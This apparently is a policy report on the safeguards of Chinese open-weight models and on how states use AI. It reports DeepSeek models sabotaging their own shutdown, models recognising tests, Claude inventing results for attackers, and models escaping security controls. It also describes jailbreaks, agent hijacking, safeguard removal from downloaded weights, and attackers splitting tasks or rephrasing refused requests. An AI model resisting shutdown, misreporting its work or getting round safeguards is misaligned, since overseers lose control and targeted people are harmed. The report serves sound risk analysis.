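Allied states learned in June that they have little control over their access. Suddenly losing the two models weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski note that governments and businesses in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The immediate damage was probably limited, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings that organisations can fix without a frontier model.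 But their dependence on the models becomes more serious as the models improve.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in case that access is withdrawn. No foreign government can switch off a model that a country runs on its own machines. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, American restrictions meant to keep AI capabilities from China could push allies towards Chinese models.

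## Safeguards on Chinese models

People who call Chinese models unsafe may mean that Chinese developers put weaker safeguards on their models than American developers do, or that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A Chinese developer could disprove the first claim with its next release. The second follows from how models work, and it applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as much as to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

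### Which safeguards outlast the release of weights

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily reverse the trained refusals that remain.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can cut off a user | None |
| Monitoring | The developer can notice suspicious requests | None |
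| Filters on requests and answers | Catch some of what the model fails to refuse | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user gets around them | Present at first, but often easy to reverse |
| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | Leaves the model less skilled | Still effective, though more training can restore some of the skill |
| Repair or withdrawal | Possible at any time | Impossible |

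A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could shut the model down worldwide and bring it back with a new filter. Moonshot could do neither with Kimi K3, because the copies are on other people's machines. Developers also cannot force improvements onto old copies. DeepSeek released a safer version of V4 Pro in August, but anyone who prefers the April version can keep using it.

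AISI points out that open-weight models also benefit legitimate users by keeping data private, allowing some kinds of safety research and giving them a stable product that no provider can change or withdraw. Loose safeguards can also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company in July because more restricted American models were less useful for the work.

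Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising safeguard for an open-weight model, because it affects the model's abilities, not only which requests it refuses. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 5 November. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot estimated the removal lowered the model's cybersecurity ability by 9.5 percentage points, but that the model still scored 81 on the company's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 33 for its predecessor.

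If both figures come from the same test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored about 90 without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot says the model still improved at cybersecurity because its general coding data was better. A program's flaws are hard to separate from its ordinary workings, so a model that understands code well will probably always learn something about attacking it. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

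### How often Chinese models refuse

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 openly malicious requests, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model develops an exploit over up to 300 turns, and it never refused.

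The contrast probably arose because the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the exploit tasks did not. Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so a developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would lose legitimate customers. But a government's hackers have no reason to state their purpose, so the ten exploit tasks are the more relevant test for them.

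GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Its answers may have been wrong.

The comparison also combines the two claims about Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, without adding filters. This fairly represents what a foreign government would get in each case, but it does not show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully, because the American companies' filters may have blocked questions that their models would otherwise have answered. GLM-5.2 might also have refused more on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

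In the joint test by CAISI and AISI in July, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either exploits or attacks on a simulated network. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had similar results with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but too inconsistently to hinder the tests.

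DeepSeek's models from 2025 had much weaker refusals than GLM-5.2. In September of that year, CAISI found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

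The American models in the 2025 evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the difference between open and closed models alone does not explain the contrast. The results suggest that DeepSeek had put less work into safety training than its American competitors. By July 2026 at least one Chinese developer had done better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model also withstood custom attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

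### Evaluations by Chinese organisations

Two safety organisations in Beijing published tests of DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek commissioned one of them, Concordia AI, whose *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of V4 Pro released on 13 August. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report describes 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous capabilities, 13 of the model's behaviour and seven of its resistance to attack.

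Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with its own April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro was less capable than the best of them in all five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and escape from human control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it did better than human experts or other human reference groups, and it might help with laboratory problems or interpreting DNA sequences. Le Monde Informatique adds that these results do not show it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. Little public evidence compares Chinese and American models in biology and chemistry, and this comparison ranks them without estimating the lag in months.

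The August version was much safer than the April one, but its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when the testers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails added around the model raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points. They helped most in biology, so running the weights without them removes the most protection there.

Concordia AI ran its attacks only through an API and did not alter the weights. The results therefore show the least that a determined user could achieve, as do CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. A government with its own copy of a model could alter the weights instead of relying on prompts.

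The other organisation, Fangcun AI, ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools, and it allowed a shutdown more often when instructed to. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas.

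In both organisations' tests, the DeepSeek model sometimes prevented its own shutdown:

| Model and tester | Condition | Sabotaged its shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro 0813, Concordia AI | Without guardrails | 40% |
| V4 Pro 0813, Concordia AI | With guardrails | 12% |
| V4.1 Flash, Fangcun AI | After a bare warning of shutdown | 39% |
| V4.1 Flash, Fangcun AI | After an explicit instruction to allow it | 2% |

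The similar figures of 40% and 39% come from different models and tests, so they don't confirm each other exactly. Both organisations found that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, which makes their ordinary behaviour hard to predict. Models from the American company Meta could also recognise safety tests, according to a Fudan University study reported in dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

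Most of Fangcun AI's published results concern whether an agent obeys the person who runs it. They are of little use for judging the risk of misuse by states, because an agent that followed every instruction would do well even if it worked for a hostile intelligence service. Concordia AI's tests of hacking and of resistance to jailbreaks are more relevant. DeepSeek paid for these tests, but the results were not good publicity for the company. American testers reached a similar conclusion about V4 Pro. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that FAR.AI had earlier called the model's safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

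### Chinese rules and voluntary measures

Chinese developers also restrict what their models say about politics. This can make a model look more tightly controlled than it is, because political censorship does not stop it from writing an exploit. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Much of what China has issued on dangerous capabilities is guidance or still in draft. The national safety framework of September 2024 included the possibility that AI might copy itself and seek power, and an expanded version in 2025 made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. In May 2026 the authorities issued guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.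 Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety tests but apparently do not require it.

The most specific proposal is a draft list of technologies whose export the government would ban or restrict. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that the list would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17 others. The bans would cover AI for cyberattacks and for generating malicious code, under conditions that refer to targets such as critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. AI that finds software flaws would need a licence rather than be banned, because it also has defensive uses.

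Large models could also need a licence if they meet any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion weights, or world-leading performance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion weights, meets the second condition. Epoch AI estimates that training the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of the compute specified in the first.

The draft may do little to stop the release of weights, however, because the Ministry of Commerce plans automatic licences for open-source models. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights, but this requirement does not ban the transfers. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after it took effect.

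An export ban also has a different purpose from a safeguard. It keeps a hacking tool from foreign users but allows a Chinese company to build one and the Chinese government to use it. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who thinks Beijing increasingly treats these capabilities as strategic assets. The US government's controls on Claude Mythos 5 in June followed much the same logic.

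On 3 November an official of China's state planning commission announced that the commission was speeding up work on broader safety standards covering every stage of a model's life, and called on developers to disclose hazards and incidents. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the government also intends to keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. Standards that allow open weights can require better refusals and testing before release, but developers still cannot control the copies people download.

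Some Chinese developers have taken safety measures of their own. Z.ai used a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, Axios reported. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release, and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model. Tencent first had two outside firms, including Fangcun AI, test Hy4. Government pressure may explain some of this, but Z.ai acted two months before the draft export ban appeared.

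A risk framework goes further than these measures for single releases by stating in advance which dangerous abilities would make a developer stop or add protection. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that also develops models, drew one up with Concordia AI in 2025. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Colville notes that Z.ai and Concordia AI published a joint report in September 2026 that proposed removing dangerous training data. The proposal does not commit Z.ai to withholding a model. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that publishing weights could make safety problems worse and said the company was considering limits on some of its models' abilities.

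### The comparison with American companies

American open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Llama have the same weakness. They pose less risk than Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly because they are less capable. If an American company published the weights of a model as strong as Mythos 5, the safeguards it had trained into the model would be about as easy to reverse as Moonshot's.

Closed American models also fail. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) reports that jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of two leading American models but not those of two others. According to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic and OpenAI also reported that summer that their models had escaped security controls and attacked outside websites. But when a closed model fails in these ways, its developer can fix it for every user at once.

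Chinese companies also differ from one another. Alibaba now keeps its flagship model closed. In Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests, Alibaba's Qwen refused some questions on safety grounds, while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none, according to Colville. A buyer would therefore learn more about a model's safeguards from its release policy and developer than from its country of origin.

The claim that Chinese developers safeguard their models less than American developers do was well supported in 2025 and is still partly true. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are the best recent evidence for it. GLM-5.2 and the August version of V4 Pro show that other Chinese developers have improved, though from a low starting point. No recent public test seems to compare Chinese and American open-weight models under the same conditions. Such a test would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the developers'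 training and how much from their decision to publish weights.

### What weaker safeguards mean for a state

Safeguards work best against people who have neither the model's weights nor the developer's cooperation. A government may have one or both.

The Chinese government could ask a developer for a version of its model without filters or trained refusals. It could do this as easily with a closed model as with an open-weight one, whatever the public version scored on a safety test. Such an arrangement can be simple. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, the testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. A Chinese developer might resist the government's request, but the safeguards on its public model would not prevent the government from obtaining such a version.

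Engineers in Russia, Iran or North Korea who download a model would face no monitoring or bans, and the model's trained refusals would at most delay them. Even removing dangerous training data protects less against a state than against an amateur, because a military hacking unit has its own exploits, tools and experts and could use them to train the model further.

Better refusals on Chinese models therefore mainly protect against ordinary criminals and unskilled attackers, who have to use the model as delivered. For a capable state, it matters more whether the developer publishes the weights. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba now does, they could refuse foreign governments' requests. But whether a company that answers to Beijing would cut off a government friendly to China is a political decision that tests of the model's safeguards cannot predict.

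## What states have done with AI so far

In the best-documented case of state hackers using AI, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group chose a closed American model rather than a Chinese one or one with downloadable weights, even though this allowed Anthropic to monitor its work and ban its accounts.

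### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins.

The operators first chose a target. Their software then split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave each one to an instance of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the use of an exploit or a stolen password and to decide which data to take.

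Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, copying and analysing a database took Claude two to six hours and the operators five to 20 minutes. In these examples, the operators supplied 1–14% of the working time. That understates their contribution, because they also picked the targets and built the software that coordinated the attack.

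Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Skilled human hackers could have done everything Anthropic described, but Claude let the group attack many organisations at once with very little human labour.

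The details deserve some caution. Anthropic did not name the victims, explain why it blamed the Chinese state or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other researchers could have compared with their own records. It based the 80–90% figure on what it saw on its own service, so the figure may miss work that the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its report encourages security teams to use AI for defence.

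### State hackers in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian operation, GTG-20006, that automated more of the work, and this time Anthropic published technical traces. The group's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link the operation to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days studying how it worked. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, in order to reach the devices of guests connected with Ukraine.

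The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If any did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none did. Attackers used to lose time whenever defenders learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic argues that, "in theory", AI now makes the defenders lose time instead, but it gives no figures for how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

Google sees a wider range of groups because it investigates break-ins at victims' organisations as well as misuse of its Gemini models. The table combines the Russian case with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) and an earlier Google report summarised by CyberScoop. The last column is a judgement based on the reported details.

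| Country | Group | Model | Use | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GTG-20006 | Claude | Phishing, break-ins, rebuilding malware | Speed, and a quick answer to detection |
| Russia | Hackers targeting Ukrainian organisations | Not named | Padding malware with harmless code | Better disguise |
| China | APT27 | Gemini | Writing software that probably manages devices for hiding the source of attacks | Speed |
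| China (suspected) | Not named | Not named | Automated search for flaws at a Japanese technology firm | Scale |
| North Korea | APT45 | Probably Gemini | Thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits | A larger stock of exploits |
| North Korea | Two groups in the earlier report | Gemini | Research on jobs at defence companies; help with faulty malware | Speed |
| Iran | One group in the earlier report | Gemini | Research on targets | Speed |

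Most of these uses saved time on work the groups already knew how to do. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase", because some attackers were using malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI was describing most malicious users and Google was describing the most inventive ones.

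By speeding up hackers' work, AI can increase its volume enough to amount to a new capability. Google Threat Intelligence Group judges that APT45 could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI.

Finding flaws that nobody else knows about, called zero-days, would be a clearer gain. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor login on a popular administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. The attackers were criminals, and Google does not think they used Gemini.

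Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. One of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At least two of the hackers were undergraduates. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* lists the case among Anthropic's evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. However, one of the students had interned at a Chinese security company, so the group were not complete beginners. Anthropic does not attribute the group to the Chinese government, though some of the data the hackers collected matched the interests of state intelligence.

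Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI agents into a working operation, and no longer in technical skill. Organising agents this way mainly takes good engineering.

### Influence operations

AI makes propaganda cheap to produce but does not ensure that people see it. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic found little sign that real people read them. Anthropic rates the reach of such operations from one to six. The highest rating in its September report was a four, for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that had a radio station to broadcast its material every day.

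The operator in that case worked in the capital, Bangui. He used Claude to write scripts, forge government documents and score the station's journalists on their articles, partly by political criteria. Anthropic links him to an organisation that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in 2023. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed such claims to anonymous sources.

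Google Threat Intelligence Group saw propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI for research, writing and translation, but none gained a breakthrough capability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms.

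Refusals by AI models stop some of this work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, so a user refused by one company's model may turn to another's.

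Governments friendly to the United States run such operations too. Anthropic attributed one, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation had about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

### Surveillance

The gains look largest in surveillance, where much of the work is reading, translating and sorting text. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit that monitored Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian communities. The unit once needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant a single office produced thousands of investigations a month, including notes on weaknesses the state could exploit.

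Anthropic also banned users it linked to Chinese police and state security offices. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to automate daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on people the authorities regarded as threats to stability. The user rephrased the request and got a list of ten private citizens, with recommendations for controlling each of them. A local state security office wrote an internal manual on using AI for this kind of work.

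One operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria, where Uyghurs had joined the new army. Claude identified people who might be receptive, wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude. One analysed 155,216 tweets and selected 39 opposition accounts. The other used it to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused direct requests to profile people, but it often helped with the software for doing so.

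In Mali, a single engineer used Claude to develop Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The engineer was a consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on AI models installed on its owner's computers, so the ban did not affect it.

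### Weapons and military intelligence

Anthropic describes six cases of weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the most advanced Chinese case, a researcher built software for choosing which enemy radars, missile sites and command posts to jam first. Midway through the project, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Account data linked him to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. A second Chinese user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the navy.

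Not all of the cases involved a government. The Russian developers of an attack drone swarm were probably freelancers, and Anthropic could not verify their claim that the defence ministry funded them. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval, but they had tested the system only in simulation and on circuit boards. In northern Yemen, a group used several instances of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and the group asked Claude to explain the failure within hours of the test.

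AI also helps with military intelligence. An Iranian user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces, using public ship data, satellite imagery and photo captions. The information was already available, so Claude only had to collect and organise it.

These projects used AI mainly for programming, analysis and paperwork, and their developers already had the relevant hardware or expertise. Anthropic's account does not show that any of the weapons reached the battlefield.

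### Military and police users of Chinese models

Some of the evidence on Chinese models comes from customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude, allowing Anthropic to see what those customers were doing.

A Kimi user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's army uploaded surveillance data on one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek. One of their tools used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

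A Russian IT operator also sent DeepSeek data from a government agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, including working login details for a government database. This is direct evidence that someone handling another state's defence data chose a Chinese model, though it doesn't show that the agency had officially adopted DeepSeek.

All three users went through a Chinese company's service instead of running downloaded weights. Because Claude answered the forwarded requests, the cases show what the users wanted but not how well Kimi or DeepSeek would have done the job.

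Two other cases involved models on private machines. The Chinese researcher who worked on jamming connected his software to a model on an internal network, and Mali's surveillance system runs on local models. Anthropic does not name the models in either case.

### Biological research

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. In its September report, Anthropic said that models from 2025 were far from able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for current models.

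The report describes five cases of biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. None of the cases shows a state using AI to build a biological weapon.

The most worrying case concerned a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application looked civilian, but a military institute would do the work. Such research can support vaccine development as well as weapons. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, which came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The platform's developer later sent sensitive questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developer returned within days.

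In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A weapons programme often can't be identified from the research alone, and even the scientists may not know they are working for one. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

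### What the companies cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from American companies that monitored their own services, so it mostly covers American models and may not show which models states use most. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with the developer. Anthropic learned of the private models in Mali and China only because their users also needed Claude.

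Companies often see only part of an operation, even on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Anthropic cannot track propaganda once its users publish it elsewhere.

The reported cases are also not a random sample, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and careless users are easier to identify. The Iranian propagandists it banned had hidden their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with Claude. A more disciplined intelligence service might never appear in such a report, or appear only as an unidentified user.

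Investigating victims' computers avoids some of these problems, because AI can leave traces whichever model the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in Russian malware stating that certain blocks of code did nothing, which suggested that the attackers had asked an AI model for filler. Another Russian program checked the computer's daylight saving settings 32 times for no useful purpose. Investigators can tell from these oddities that a model wrote the code, but not which one, and a careful attacker would remove them.

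The published cases give a minimum for how much states use AI. They cannot show what share of that use involves open-weight models. Even if company reports described no attacks using downloaded models, that would be weak evidence that none had happened.

### What a model adds for a state

Marginal uplift is the difference a model makes to what its user can achieve, and its size depends on what the model is compared with. Claude clearly saved the GTG-1002 hackers a great deal of labour compared with having no AI. To judge the value of an American lead, however, it is better to compare Claude with the best model the hackers could have used instead, such as an open-weight model from some months earlier.

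Uplift also depends on what the state already has, and a model that saves labour helps a large hacking force more in absolute terms than a small one. If AI does 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign and human labour is the only limit, each hacker could handle five to ten times as many targets. A state with 1,000 hackers would gain the equivalent of 4,000–9,000 more, while a state with ten would gain 40–90. The real gains would be smaller, since people have to check the model's claims and good targets run out.

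AI can also let a state do work for which it lacks the skills. China's intelligence services presumably have Arabic speakers, so Claude saved them time at most in the Syrian operation, but it made the work possible for the operator himself, who knew no Arabic. A small state with few engineers is in much the same position as that operator. The Malian system suggests that one consultant with Claude can do work that would otherwise take a team.

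Biological weapons also require laboratories, samples and trained staff, which a model cannot supply. AI could help a state with an established programme plan and analyse experiments faster, but a state without one could not easily put the advice into practice.

### Which states a lag affects

A lag of several months matters when a state needs an ability that only the newest models have but cannot access them. Much of the activity described here did not require such an ability. Apart from one attempt at distillation, Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos models in its cases of misuse. The users relied on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, though some of the Opus models were recent.

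The GTG-1002 campaign gives a rough measure of the delay. It took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got about as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber range. A similar group could therefore probably have run such a campaign with GLM-5.2 about nine months after the original. The comparison is approximate because the cyber range is a simulated network, whereas the campaign had 30 real targets, and the group's own software did part of the work.

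China and Russia have skilled hackers who can make up for many of a weaker model's failures. For them, a lag in AI matters most in the most advanced tasks, such as taking over a hardened network without human help. An older model can help North Korean hackers fix faulty malware and help Iranian or Chinese officials sort social media posts.

States with few specialists depend more on a model that can finish a difficult job by itself, so Chinese developers' lag may delay these states' first serious hacking campaigns longer than it delays Russia's or China's. The lag offers less protection against domestic surveillance, since Mali's surveillance system already runs on local models.

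## Whether a lead lowers the risk of misuse by states

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American developers have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not quote him on how being ahead protects anyone. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

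1. American models reach dangerous capabilities first.
2. Hostile states cannot use those capabilities in the meantime.
3. The delay is long enough for defenders to act.
4. Defenders do act.
5. Followers will release the same capabilities with weaker safeguards.

Therefore, a longer lead lowers the risk of misuse by states.

The premises depend on one another. A state that can already use an American model doesn't have to wait for a follower to match it. If defenders do nothing with the delay, the attack comes later but does as much damage.

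### Being first and keeping others out

The evidence so far supports the first premise for hacking. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, and the first models to take over the harder Zero Energy range were also American. For biological and chemical weapons, the premise is an extrapolation, because no public test seems to measure how far Chinese models lag. The premise also covers only models that outsiders can examine. A Chinese military laboratory could train a model in one narrow skill, as Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and never publish it. But Z.ai's specialised training only brought GLM-5.3 close to a four-month-old American model, so specialisation has not yet given a Chinese developer the lead.

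Being first also has a cost, because it gives others something to copy or steal before Chinese developers could probably have built it themselves.

The second premise is false for models on general sale. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide (Chhabra, 2025). That same month, it detected the GTG-1002 hackers using Claude Code. Roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic later attributed to three Chinese developers, also got past its restrictions.

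An account is less useful to a state than a copy of the model, however, because the developer can monitor the account and close it. The premise is also more plausible for restricted models. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse mentioned no state operation that used a Mythos model. Still, a few hobbyists used Mythos Preview for two weeks before their use became public, and a disciplined intelligence service might have gone unnoticed for longer.

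A longer lead does not make American models harder to steal, and it may give states more reason to try. Stealing the best American model saves a state four months if the best model it can download is four months behind, but two years if the gap is two years, which would justify a much more expensive operation. Lengthening the lead therefore lowers the risk only if companies improve their security at the same time.

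### How much time defenders have

AISI regards the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. They cannot use all of this preparation window, because they first have to get access to the new closed model and then need time to repair their systems. What remains is

margin = lag − delay before access − repair time.

The table shows two illustrative cases. The lags are the two ends of AISI's range for hacking, but the one month for access and five months for repairs are invented.

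| Event | Seven-month lag | Four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| An American model reaches the capability | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Defenders get access | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| Defenders finish repairing critical systems | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| The capability is available without safeguards | Month 7 | Month 4 |
| Margin | One month left | Two months short |

A three-month difference in the lag determines whether the defenders finish in time. In practice, protection would increase gradually. If the defenders work at a steady pace, they will have repaired 60% of the critical systems by the fourth month, and a sensible defender repairs the most dangerous weaknesses first. But an attacker may need only one of the systems still unrepaired.

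Saving a month on access or repairs helps defenders as much as adding a month to the lead. Estimates from the Institute for Progress imply that doubling the American advantage in computing power would lengthen the lead by about three months. Cutting the repair time from five months to two would help defenders just as much, and would do so against every attacker, including one who had stolen the American model.

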